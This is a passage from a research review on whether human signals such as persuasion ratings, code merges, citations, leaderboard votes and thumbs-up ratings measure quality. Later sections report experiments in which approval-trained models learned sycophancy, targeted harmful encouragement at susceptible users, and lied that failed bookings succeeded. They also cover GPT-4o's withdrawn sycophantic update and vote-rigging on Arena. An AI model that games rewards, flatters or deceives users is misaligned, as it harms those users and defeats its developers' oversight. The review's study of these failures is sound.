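Controlled experiments can measure a change of view directly. Participants rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talk to a persuader and then rate their agreement again. A control group has no persuasive conversation, and the effect is the difference between the groups' average final ratings. This method can detect small changes and doesn't require anyone to admit in public that they were wrong.

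In 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues measured how much 19 models changed the opinions of 76,977 UK adults on 707 political issues. Reading a 200-word message by GPT-4o moved opinions by 6.1 percentage points, and a conversation with it moved them by about 9. A month later, 36% to 42% of the conversation's effect remained. If changes of view on r/ChangeMyView fade at a similar rate, a delta greatly overstates the lasting effect of many arguments. The rates may differ, though, because survey participants may care less about an issue than people who have written a post about it.

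*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders, which the experiments above did not. The study randomly assigned people to talk to one or the other, so both kinds of persuader had similar audiences, unlike in the Zurich comparison. Ordinary crowd-workers moved attitudes by 4.7 points compared with the control group, and elite debaters, including four world champions, moved them by 8.3. The AI beat the crowd-workers by 8.2 points and the debaters by 4.6, which puts its effect at about 12.9.

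Among people who initially opposed the position they were assigned, 48% switched to supporting it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to the various groups of human persuaders. In a separate study of behaviour, AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at raising real donations for Save the Children. OpenAI's 2024 conclusion that its models did not outperform the best human writers is therefore a poor guide to how persuasive newer models can be in conversation.

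In these studies, as in the Zurich experiment, AI was more persuasive than typical people and most skilled persuaders. Personal information made little difference. In the Zurich experiment, the delta rate was 18.0% with it and 16.8% without it, a difference that could be chance, and Hackenburg and colleagues found an average gain of 0.43 points on the attitude scale. The controlled experiments also suggest that AI's advantage doesn't depend on the audience having asked to be persuaded.

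Effect sizes are harder to compare. In the Zurich experiment, the generic models earned about six times as many deltas as people did, but in the 2026 experiments the AI moved attitudes less than three times as far as crowd-workers and about 1.6 times as far as elite debaters. This difference may arise partly because a comment earns a delta only if its effect is large enough to prompt an award, so a moderate improvement in persuasiveness can greatly increase the number of deltas. For example, if the effects of comments follow a normal distribution and 2.7% of human comments are above the threshold, raising the average effect by about one standard deviation puts 17% above it, about six times as many.

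The AI may also have won for different reasons in live chat and on r/ChangeMyView. In live chat, it wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. People on r/ChangeMyView can write as much as they like and take hours to do it, so speed can't explain the AI's lead there in the same way.

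## Do merged code and citations measure technical and research ability?

Merges and citations, unlike upvotes, come from people who work in the field and usually know more than a typical voter. But these people also consider things other than quality when deciding what to merge or cite, and the merge or citation doesn't show which factor was decisive.

### What a merge records

A maintainer who merges a pull request has decided that the change improves the project. The code presumably looked correct, but the maintainer also had to want the change, find that its style fit the project, and trust the contributor enough to accept it after whatever checking there was time for. A problem with any one of these can lead to a refusal.

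*Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) classified 562 unmerged pull requests by coding agents, programs that use a language model to write and submit code changes. No person had responded meaningfully to 228 of them. Another 142 duplicated other work, and 99 failed automated checks. Only 19 were unmerged because the solution was wrong and 15 because it was incomplete. Maintainers may have ignored some changes because the code looked bad at a glance, but a researcher who labelled all 562 as bad code would mostly be labelling pull requests that were ignored or duplicated other work.

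Whether a project merges code depends heavily on trust in the contributor. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,262 changes that agents had written to make software faster. Acceptance rose from 31–37% to 70% with the number of the agent's earlier changes that the same project had merged. Changes with tests did no better than those without. The paper cites a 2014 study of 659,501 pull requests, from before coding agents existed, in which a contributor's history and social ties with a project also helped more than tests did. Relying on a contributor's record is sensible for a busy maintainer, but it means that identical code can have different chances of being merged depending on who submits it.

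Qi and colleagues also re-ran 30 of the merged changes. Eighteen delivered the claimed improvement, three delivered less than claimed, and nine brought no significant gain or slowed the software. Fourteen of the 30 changed how the program behaved on inputs that the tests didn't cover. In another case, maintainers merged a supposedly 85-fold speed-up about an hour after an agent submitted it, and nobody reported repeating the measurement. Thirty changes are too few for a precise failure rate, but they show that a merge doesn't confirm a claim the maintainer couldn't easily check.

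### Merge rates of AI agents

Ehsani and colleagues also found that 71.5% of 33,596 agent pull requests to GitHub projects with more than 100 stars were merged. The last column of the table comes from Qi and colleagues, who used a later version of the same dataset.

| Agent | Pull requests | Share merged | Account that opens the pull request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 21,799 | 82.6% | The person using the agent |
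| Cursor | 1,541 | 65.2% | The person using the agent |
| Claude Code | 459 | 59.0% | The person using the agent |
| Devin | 4,827 | 53.8% | A bot |
| Copilot | 4,970 | 43.0% | A bot |

The three agents with the highest merge rates all submit code through their user's account, and Qi and colleagues found that this user usually merges the change. A bot's pull request needs someone else to merge it. The rates therefore compare people approving code they had requested with people approving code from a bot. The median decision times in *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) fit this pattern, at under an hour for Codex, 9 hours for Devin and 13 for Copilot. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a finding that 61.4% of agent pull requests have no record of human review.

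The choice of tasks affects merge rates as well. In the data from Ehsani and colleagues, 84% of documentation changes went in but only 64% of bug fixes, and all five agents did better on documentation. Suppose two agents both achieve exactly these rates, but documentation makes up 20% of agent A's work and 80% of agent B's:

A: 0.2 × 84% + 0.8 × 64% = 68%
B: 0.8 × 84% + 0.2 × 64% = 80%

B leads by 12 points even though it is no better at either kind of task. If B were 5 points worse at both, it would still lead 75% to 68%.

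Task choice doesn't explain the gap between Codex and Devin, though. If Codex had kept its merge rate for each kind of task but taken on Devin's mix of tasks, its overall rate would still have been about 83%. The gap must come from code quality, the projects or the people doing the merging, and we can't separate these using the overall rates.

The choice of projects can reverse a comparison. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe, 2026) examined 349,156 pull requests containing code that sets up servers and networks. Some developers had submitted agent-written code without declaring it in the pull request, leaving traces only in the individual commits. Projects merged 87.4% of these pull requests, compared with 78.9% of those without traces of an agent, which the researchers counted as human. Within the same project, however, undeclared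 agent code was merged 4 percentage points less often than human code. Its overall rate was higher because developers submitted it to projects that merge more pull requests in general. Those projects merged 86.2% of human pull requests, while other projects merged 75.6%.

The human rate is also an unreliable baseline. Barrak and colleagues estimate that people never meant to merge 28.7% of the human pull requests that were closed without merging, compared with 3.4% for undeclared agent code. The human estimate is rough, plus or minus 14 points, but counting these pull requests as failures makes people look worse than they are.

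Even the ranking of agents depends on the sample. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) ranks Claude first among the agents it compares. Claude Code's merge rate was 59% in the table, but *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that projects merged 83.8% of 567 pull requests written with it. Only 54.9% of those merged pull requests went in without further changes, so many merges reflect work done after the agent's first attempt.

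### Tests taken from merged code

SWE-bench, a widely used test of coding ability, uses merged code in a different way. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* describes how each task starts from a problem report in one of 12 open-source Python projects and the pull request that solved it. The model receives the report and the code as it stood before the fix, and writes a patch. Two sets of tests then grade the patch:

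- Fail-to-pass tests failed before the original fix and passed after it, so they check whether the patch solves the problem.
- Pass-to-pass tests passed both before and after, so they check whether the patch breaks anything else.

A patch has to pass both sets of tests. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that people screened for faults. The maintainers approved only the original fix, but the benchmark uses that fix's tests, instead of the maintainers' judgement, to assess every other solution.

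In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of SWE-bench's 12 projects reviewed 296 AI patches, of which 265 had passed the tests. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, didn't tell them which patches came from a model. It mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had merged years earlier, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a rate of 34% would become 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. On average, the models' SWE-bench scores were 24 percentage points above their adjusted acceptance rates.

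Some rejections concerned only style or the project's standards. Others were for patches that broke existing code or didn't solve the problem, failures that the tests should ideally have caught. The models had one attempt, whereas a human contributor could have revised the patch after a maintainer's comments. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so current models may do considerably better.

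The 68% pass rate implies that almost a third of patches that once passed review would not pass again unchanged. However, the maintainers did the repeat review without their usual automated checks, and asking for changes is milder than refusing a patch outright. On average, they rated the human patches as 90% of the way to being acceptable. With only 47 patches, the true pass rate could be anywhere from about 55% to 80%, and METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty.

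### Errors in tests used as rewards

Developers also train coding agents on tasks of this kind. An agent's patch earns a reward of 1 if it passes every hidden test and 0 otherwise, so the tests are the labels. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu et al., November 2026) audited SWE-Gym, a collection of 2,438 such tasks. Two language models looked for tests that would reject a correct fix, such as a test that calls an internal function the problem report never mentions. To confirm an error, a model had to write a reasonable alternative fix and show that the test rejected it.

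The audit found such tests in 1,091 of the 2,001 tasks judged (55%). Among 1,854 different passing patches for tasks that had survived the audit, the models judged 26% wrong and couldn't decide on another 37%. When two of the researchers checked small samples by hand, both agreed with the models on 33 of 45 suspect test conditions. Of 15 patches the models had judged wrong, one researcher considered 10 wrong and the other 12. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but the errors are clearly common.

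METR's reviewers, by contrast, found only one problem out of 27 in which the tests had rejected a valid patch. This is compatible with the 55% figure, which is the share of tasks in which at least one reasonable fix fails. Most correct fixes for those tasks may still pass. METR also used tasks that people had already screened, though screening misses many flaws. Epoch AI, a research group, once estimated that 5–10% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified were flawed, and now labels the whole test "Flawed" on its benchmark page. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2026 audit in which OpenAI found that tests rejected valid solutions in most of the tasks that models often failed.

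These errors affect training unevenly. In Zhang and colleagues' method, the model makes eight attempts at a task and learns from the differences in reward between them. If a bad test rejects all eight, the model learns nothing and the task only wastes computing time. The harm comes from tasks the model sometimes solves, because the reward may go to whichever attempt happened to match an unspecified detail. About 74% of the tasks the model never solved had a test that rejected correct fixes, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved.

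Training on audited tasks instead of the originals raised scores on two benchmarks by 2.4 and 2.7 points. Dropping the tasks that the model never solved brought no such gain, and adding tests that caught a quarter of the wrong patches made no detectable difference. Mislabelled rewards seem to have done modest harm here, though both benchmarks also grade patches with tests from merged code and may have some of the same faults.

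### Citations as a measure of scientific taste

Tong and colleagues made the most ambitious recent use of citations as labels. They paired papers for training only when the more cited one led by at least 8 citations and by at least 30% of its own total. Given titles and abstracts, their best judge picked the more cited paper in 82.7% of test pairs, up from 69.7% before training. GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% without this training. A pair counted as correct only if the model picked the more cited paper in both orders of presentation, so random guessing would score about 25%.

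Tong and colleagues define a paper's potential impact as its expected total of future citations. Under that definition, a citation-based label can be a noisy measure of impact, but it can't measure the wrong thing. The accuracy figures can't show whether highly cited research is better research.

The judge also picked the paper with better reviews in 88.5% of pairs from ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and the paper with more online attention in 86.3%. But the ICLR test compared papers from the top and bottom tenths of the ratings, with a typical gap of 6.1 points on a ten-point scale, so it included few closely rated pairs. The judge's success at predicting online attention suggests that part of what it learned is what makes a topic popular. An author's reputation doesn't fully explain the results, because training still helped when both papers in a pair were linked to the same researcher.

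Tong and colleagues then used a smaller judge to train a model that proposes research ideas. Three language models picked its ideas over those of the untrained version 81.5% of the time. When the reward came from a judge that had never been trained on citations, they did so 73.0% of the time, so most of the gain over 50% didn't require citation data. Nobody has carried out the proposed research, so the experiment shows which ideas other models rate as promising, not whether the research would succeed.

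Citations also depend on more than the work itself. *SciImpact* (2026) reviews studies that predict them from an author's history, a paper's age and cumulative advantage (the tendency of well-cited papers to attract more citations). *LLM4Impact* (2026) gives its prediction model a paper's venue, institution, authors and references along with its text. These features can predict citations without causing them, since good researchers may gather at well-known institutions. But cumulative advantage can itself raise citations, much like an early lead on Reddit, because researchers are more likely to come across, and so cite, papers that others cite.

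One recent benchmark includes such influences in its answer key. *The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)* (Gao, Li et al., 2026) compares models' judgments of the value of papers with a "gold-standard" score from 0 to 100. Citations make up 29.5% of the score, the journal's prestige 15.3%, and the size and international spread of the team 10.1%. A paper could therefore gain about 10 points by adding authors from more countries, with no change to its text. Gao and colleagues set the weight of each component, including those meant to capture novelty, according to how well it predicted recognition, measured by citations and journal prestige.

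### Decisions by journals and conferences

Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, object that citations take years to accumulate and depend on prestige and author networks. They instead judged each paper by the standing of the journal that published it. They extracted a short pitch from each paper, containing its research question and theory, and trained models to predict which of four tiers the journal belonged to. In management research, the best model was right 59.2% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. A majority vote of journal editors and editorial board members was right 41.6% of the time, excluding ties.

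This doesn't show that the model judges ideas better than editors do. Journals also consider methods and results, which Gong and colleagues had removed from the pitches, so the editors lacked much of what they normally rely on. The model had seen 4,479 pitches with their tiers and may have learned the journals' preferences for certain topics. The editors also hardly agreed on the exact tier (chance-corrected agreement was 0.05), though they agreed better, at 0.31, on a measure that gives credit for near misses.

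Two experiments at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, show how much a single acceptance decision depends on chance. In 2014, the organisers sent about 170 of 1,678 submissions to two separate committees (*Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, 2021). They repeated the experiment in 2021, and *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports the results for 882 papers. The committees didn't know that a second group was reviewing the same paper.

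In 2021, the two committees disagreed on 203 papers (23.0%). That may sound low, but both committees rejected most papers, so they would often have agreed by luck. Each accepted about 22.7%, and if they had done so at random, they would have disagreed on

2 × 0.227 × 0.773 ≈ 35.1%

of the papers. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected 50.6%. The 2014 figure was 49.5%, although the conference had grown more than fivefold in between.

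This matters for anyone who turns decisions into preference pairs. Suppose a committee accepts paper A and rejects paper B, and a researcher labels A as better. In 2021, a second committee would have accepted A with a probability of 49.4% and B with a probability of 14.9%. Treating the two decisions as independent, a rerun would produce

the same label: 0.494 × 0.851 ≈ 42%
the opposite label: 0.506 × 0.149 ≈ 8%
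no label, because both papers got the same decision: about 50%.

When the rerun produces a label, it matches the original about 85% of the time. Decisions are therefore a usable but noisy source of pairs, and a model that agreed with them perfectly would have learned some decisions that one committee made by chance.

Using only papers chosen for special presentations makes the problem worse, because the two committees picked 29 and 25 such papers and agreed on three. More reviewing might not produce a single correct ranking either, because co-authors surveyed that year disagreed about a third of the time on which of their joint papers was better.

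### Experts compared with crowds

Many voters can't tell whether a text is correct, which is a serious weakness of crowd votes. Experts avoid it because maintainers can run a change and reviewers can follow a proof, if they take the time. But merges and citations have biases similar to those in voting. A contributor's record influences whether their code is merged, much as gold badges seem to influence votes, and papers gain citations partly because they already have them.

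Expert decisions are also noisier than large vote totals because very few people make each one. When hundreds of people vote on an answer, their individual quirks mostly cancel out, but a merge may depend on one maintainer's judgment on a given day, and a conference decision on three or four reviewers. Averaging over thousands of pull requests or papers reduces this noise, so expert signals are better suited to comparing large groups than to labelling single items. Averaging doesn't remove the effects of easier tasks, friendlier projects or users who merge their own agents' code.

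## How are the signals gamed, by people and by models in training?

When people benefit from a signal, some of them try to raise the signal instead of the quality it is meant to measure. Upvotes bring reputation on Stack Overflow, stars make a software project look trustworthy, and a high place on a leaderboard helps sell an AI model. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) cites the social scientist Donald Campbell, who argued that the more people use a number to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it.

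Selecting the top items makes the problem worse. Suppose a site has 10,000 answers whose quality is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For 9,000 of them, the score equals the quality. The writers of the other 1,000 use a trick, such as asking friends to vote, that adds 1 point to the score without changing the quality.

| Answers selected | Without the trick | With the trick | Share with the trick |
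|---|---|---|---|
| All | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10% |
| Score above 1 | 1,428 | 500 | 26% |
| Score above 2 | 205 | 159 | 44% |
| Score above 3 | 12 | 23 | 65% |

Across all 10,000 answers, score and quality correlate at 0.96, so a general check would find almost nothing wrong. But about two thirds of the top 35 answers used the trick. They are still good, with an average quality of about 2.7, but their scores are on average about 0.65 points too high for their quality. A researcher who collects only a site's highest-scoring texts will therefore get a larger share of vote-seeking texts than the site has overall.

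### Votes and stars

*Reputation Gaming in Stack Overflow* (2021) describes six kinds of fraud on the site, four of which aim to raise a user's reputation. In a voting ring, for example, several accounts upvote one another's posts. Other users exploit the rewards for earning badges, editing posts or answering questions that carry a bounty. Outsiders have trouble detecting this fraud because the site removes suspicious posts and its public data don't identify who cast each vote. The researchers had to look for suspicious patterns in posts, then check whether Stack Overflow had removed reputation from the users they flagged. This method can confirm individual cases, but it can't reveal fraud that both the researchers and the site missed.

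Reddit publishes a comment's score but not which accounts voted on it, so outsiders can't look for groups that vote together. Even a small group could affect scores. In the experiment by Glenski and Weninger, a single random upvote raised a Reddit post's final score by 11% on average. A few coordinated votes could also reverse a preference pair if the two scores were close, which is another reason to prefer pairs with a wide gap.

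GitHub stars are easier to investigate because anyone can see which account gave each star and when. Hao He and colleagues searched 326 million stars from July 2019 to December 2024 for two patterns. One was an account that starred a single project and did almost nothing else. The other was a group of at least 50 accounts, many of which had starred the same ten or more projects at around the same time. Accounts run by a seller of stars have to act together in this way to deliver on schedule.

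The search found about 6 million suspected fake stars. Some were on popular projects that probably hadn't bought any, since fake accounts also star well-known projects to look normal. He and colleagues therefore kept only projects with a sudden burst of suspect stars that made up more than half of a month's total and more than a tenth of the all-time total. That left 18,617 projects with 3.81 million suspect stars from about 301,000 accounts.

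Suspected fake stars make up only about 1.2% of all the stars in the data, but they affect a much larger share of the projects that look popular. In July 2024, the peak month, 16.7% of the projects that received at least 50 stars had run a suspected fake-star campaign.

To test their detector, He and colleagues checked how many of the projects it flagged had disappeared from GitHub, which removes fraudulent ones. About 90% had, compared with 5% of a random sample of projects with at least 50 stars. For accounts, the figures were 57% and 4%. The detector also found 81% of the projects in a known malware campaign. These results are good evidence that most of the flagged projects were fraudulent, but a flag doesn't prove that any particular project was.

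Many of the deleted projects had names that suggested pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots, and He and colleagues think most were malware in disguise. One malware project had 111 stars, at least 109 of them suspect. It would have passed the 100-star minimum that Ehsani and colleagues used to choose projects for their study of coding agents, although a fake project would rarely contain the pull requests they were studying.

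More ordinary projects, many of them about AI or blockchain, seem to buy stars for publicity, and get little for their money. A 10% rise in a project's fake stars was associated with about 0.7% more real stars the next month and 0.3% more the month after, then a small long-term loss. The same rise in real stars was associated with 3.6% more real stars a month later. These are correlations, and inexperienced maintainers may be more likely both to buy stars and to run projects that fade. Only 78 of the flagged projects appeared in an archive of GitHub's Trending page covering five programming languages. He and colleagues take this as a sign that GitHub's selection method filters out most superficially popular projects.

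### Rigging votes on Chatbot Arena

AI developers compete for votes on Chatbot Arena (now Arena), where a visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site ranks the models with the Bradley–Terry formula, rescaled so that a model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their comparisons.

Voters don't see the models' names until after they vote, which is meant to stop them from voting for a favourite. But models have recognisable habits of wording. According to *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), a simple program could tell with more than 95% accuracy whether a chosen model had written an answer. In a simulation, roughly a thousand dishonest votes were enough to change the ranking. An attacker would need many more visits than that to cast them, because any one model appears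 in few comparisons. In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025), Min, Pang and colleagues needed only hundreds of votes in a simulation based on about 1.7 million real votes.

Both groups warned the site before publishing. Its operators said they knew of no actual attempt to manipulate the leaderboard. They already had bot protection and limits on voting, and were adding logins and other checks. The simulations therefore show how vulnerable a voting site can be, but they don't estimate how many of Arena's votes are dishonest.

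### Testing many versions in private

A developer can also gain an advantage from honest votes. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some companies tested several private versions of a model on the site without having to publish all the scores. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google tested 10 in the same three months. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters its own models in the ranking.

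A company that picks the highest of several scores is partly picking good luck. If each score s is the model's true strength plus a random error, then for two or more equally strong versions,

average of max(s₁, s₂, …, s_N) > true strength.

Singh and colleagues showed how large the random error can be by submitting two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

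Arena replied that the difference between the identical copies' scores was ordinary noise, because their margins of error, roughly 20 points either way, overlapped. That is correct, but a company that can choose which score to publish benefits from the noise by picking the highest.

The two sides also disagree about how much a score gains from testing several versions of a model and keeping the best. Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one part of their paper, and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Arena objected that these numbers depend on how much variation the simulation assumes, and put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. As a rough check, suppose 27 equally good versions each have a score with a 95% margin of error of 20 points. The best score would then be about 20 points too high on average. A 20-point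 lead implies an expected win rate of only 53%, but it can be worth several places on a crowded leaderboard.

Arena argues that the bias shrinks towards zero as new visitors vote on the released model. It promised that if a company had tested more than ten versions at once, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had arrived. New votes correct for luck but not for vote-seeking, because if one of the 27 versions won by being chattier, new visitors will probably like the chattiness too. Arena also says that private testing helps companies find their best models, which is true only to the extent that visitors vote for quality. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, was disappointed that the site's first response didn't address the incentive to submit dozens of models and publish only the best score.

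Developers with access to Arena's votes and prompts have a further advantage. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a training mixture from 0% to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test made from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. Arena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and uses an AI judge instead of human voters. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how far a model would climb on the real leaderboard, but it suggests that developers can train for Arena's kind of prompt without making a model much better in general.

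### Length, formatting and tone

Visitors to the site also respond to how an answer looks. The group that ran it in 2024 estimated this effect in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) by adding four features to the Bradley–Terry formula: the answer's length and its numbers of lists, headers and bold phrases. The chance that model A beats model B becomes

P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄),

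where each β is a model's strength apart from style, each z is the difference between the two answers in one feature, and each γ is that feature's effect on votes. For length, z starts out as

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B),

so that 40 words against 20 counts as a large difference (0.33) and 520 against 500 as a tiny one (0.02). LMSYS then rescaled the differences to make the features comparable.

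Length had the largest effect, at 0.249, while the other three were between 0.019 and 0.031. If the rescaling gave each difference a standard deviation of 1, as is usual, an answer longer by one standard deviation would win about 56% of the time against one from an equally strong model. That equals an advantage of about 43 points on Arena's scale, twice the gain from luck in the example with 27 versions.

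Correcting for all four features moved GPT-4o-mini from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 6th to 4th and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th.

In 2025, Arena began correcting its ranking for emojis and tone as well. Answers with a very positive tone beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Neutral answers usually lost to every other tone except "negative". Even very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, possibly because some visitors had asked to be insulted. After the correction, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.7 rose.

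The 2024 correction did not adjust for tone. The method covers only features that someone has thought to count, so a developer who wants votes can exploit the others. The correction may also remove real quality, as length balancing can in LitBench. An answer that explains its reasoning step by step is longer and may also be better, and the formula would attribute some of that improvement to length.

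Correcting for style also can't make voters notice mistakes. *Style Over Substance* (2025) reports that answers with factual errors received better ratings than answers that were too short or contained grammatical errors. A model can therefore do well under such ratings by giving fluent, thorough answers, even if they are wrong.

### Thumbs-up data and the GPT-4o update

A model trained on users' approval can learn to seek votes without anyone intending it. OpenAI believes this was part of what went wrong with the GPT-4o update it withdrew in April 2025. The update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal, and these probably favoured agreeable replies. According to OpenAI, the ratings and other changes together weakened the influence of a main reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement).

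An invented example shows how adding a useful signal can have this effect. Suppose a frank reply gets 0.8 from the main signal and 0.5 from users' thumbs, while a flattering reply gets 0.6 and 0.9. If thumbs make up a quarter of the total reward, the frank reply wins:

frank: 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.725
flattering: 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.675.

If thumbs make up half of the score, the flattering reply wins by 0.75 to 0.65. It moves ahead once their share passes one third, even though each reply's rating on each signal stays the same.

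OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. A user clicks thumbs up or down soon after reading a reply, when agreement feels pleasant and the results of bad advice haven't yet appeared. The company said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

The model's results on behaviour tests generally looked good, but none of OpenAI's pre-launch tests tracked sycophancy specifically. OpenAI later decided that such problems could block a launch even when the measured results are good.

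OpenAI has given only an early assessment of the causes. It changed several things at once, including how the model used memory of earlier conversations, and has not said how much each change contributed. The episode is therefore weak evidence about the effect of thumbs-up and thumbs-down data alone. Experiments can better isolate the effect of approval, but so far they have mostly used simulated audiences.

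### Experiments with simulated approval

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) trained a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on the approval of users simulated by other language models. The trained model learned to tell users what they wanted to hear about politics and personal problems, even when this encouraged harmful behaviour. In a booking service, it learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded, because users couldn't see the error and liked the good news.

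The researchers designed many of these users to reward bad replies, so it isn't surprising that the model learned to give them. In the more informative experiment, only 2% of the users in the personal conversations rewarded bad replies. The model learned to recognise those users from hints about their character and encouraged their harmful plans, but gave nearly everyone else appropriate advice.

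If training rewards a model only for approval, its best strategy is to give each user whatever that user will approve of. Suppose 98 users in 100 approve only of sound advice and 2 approve only of encouragement. A model that gives everyone sound advice gets 98 approvals, but a model that can tell the two groups apart gets 100 by giving the 2 encouragement instead. The average satisfaction score would rise slightly, so it would not reveal the harm to those 2 users.

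Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity also mostly failed to detect the problem. When Williams and colleagues added ordinary safety examples to the training, the model did better on these tests but remained harmful in the personal conversations. They also used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking service, this stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but the model began to talk users out of booking.

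The experiment involved no real users, and its 8-billion-parameter model from 2024 is weak by current standards. It shows that this kind of training can produce selective harm if some users reward it, but not how many real users do.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, used a more ordinary audience, which they had not designed to reward bad behaviour. Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign messages for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. For each item, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people with different personalities chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning messages. In one version of the training, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments, with these results:

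| Task and model | Wins against the untrained model | False or misleading messages before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

False or misleading messages became more common in five of the six cases, although the models were instructed to be truthful. One sales pitch said that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description didn't mention. A post about a bombing raised the reported death toll from 78 to 80. As in the booking service, a false claim could win approval because the simulated audience couldn't check it. The audience saw only the messages, not the product description or news story.

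The paper's most striking figure, a 188.6% increase in disinformation, is Qwen's rise from 1.7% to 4.8% on social media. With 1,024 news stories in the test, that would be an increase from about 17 false posts to about 49, which is too large to put down to chance. The other increases are much smaller. In sales, Qwen's increase would be about four messages, and its win rate barely changed. The abstract pairs gains from one training run with harms from another, which makes the sales and election results look neater than they are.

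Llama's social media posts won more often after training while containing fewer false claims, so more approval doesn't always mean less honesty. El and Zou compared the trained models with the originals and with each other, but not with a model trained on randomly chosen messages. That comparison would have helped separate the effect of choosing winning messages from the effect of further training of any kind.

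The gain in approval carried over to people in the one case tested with human participants. They preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), close to the 55.9% the model achieved with the simulated audience. But false claims had risen by only about 0.3 percentage points in that case, so they can explain very little of the preference.

### Scoring with a signal and optimising for it

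A signal can rank existing answers well and still be a poor target for training. The people who wrote those answers used flattery, padding or false confidence only as far as it suited them, so most of the variation in votes could still come from quality. But training strengthens whatever raises the reward, including habits that were rare or mild in the original answers.

Suppose that flattery of strength t lowers a reply's quality by t²/4, and that readers give a score equal to the reply's quality plus t. A reply that would otherwise have quality q then has

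quality = q − t²/4
score = q − t²/4 + t.

If human writers keep t below 0.5, flattery lowers the quality of their answers by at most 0.06 points and raises their scores by at most 0.44 points. When q varies much more than that between answers, the scores rank most answers correctly. But a model trained to maximise the score will raise t to 2, which adds 1 point to the score and takes 1 point off the quality, even though readers still vote by the same rule.

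A reward model adds its own errors because it has to predict how people would vote on text unlike any in its data. If longer answers usually won among the human-written examples, the reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where readers would lose patience. The model in training can exploit such an error without deliberately looking for it, because once it produces a few replies that benefit, training makes similar replies more common.

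The danger grows with stronger optimisation, as it does with stricter selection in the example with 10,000 answers. When a reward model only chooses between two drafts, its errors have little effect. They can have more when it picks the best of 16, as the Zurich researchers' judge model did, and thousands of training steps can push a model's writing far from anything that voters saw. The 78% agreement with Reddit votes on LitBench therefore shows how well a reward model judges stories that people wrote for Reddit, but doesn't establish how well it would judge stories from a system trained to maximise its scores.

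Researchers who train a model on approval need to check its outputs against a measure not used in the reward. For a sales pitch, that could mean comparing each claim with the product description. Williams and colleagues recommend looking closely at the kinds of conversations used in training, because general tests may not contain the cues that trigger the harmful behaviour.

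## Do one community's labels hold for other people and other text?

A vote on Reddit records what one forum's readers thought of a comment written for that forum. Researchers usually want to use votes more widely, for example to train a chatbot for people who have never visited the forum. Transfer is how well the labels hold in such cases. There is less evidence about transfer than the number of models trained on votes would suggest, and some of the best-known figures measure something else.

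### Forums that reward different answers

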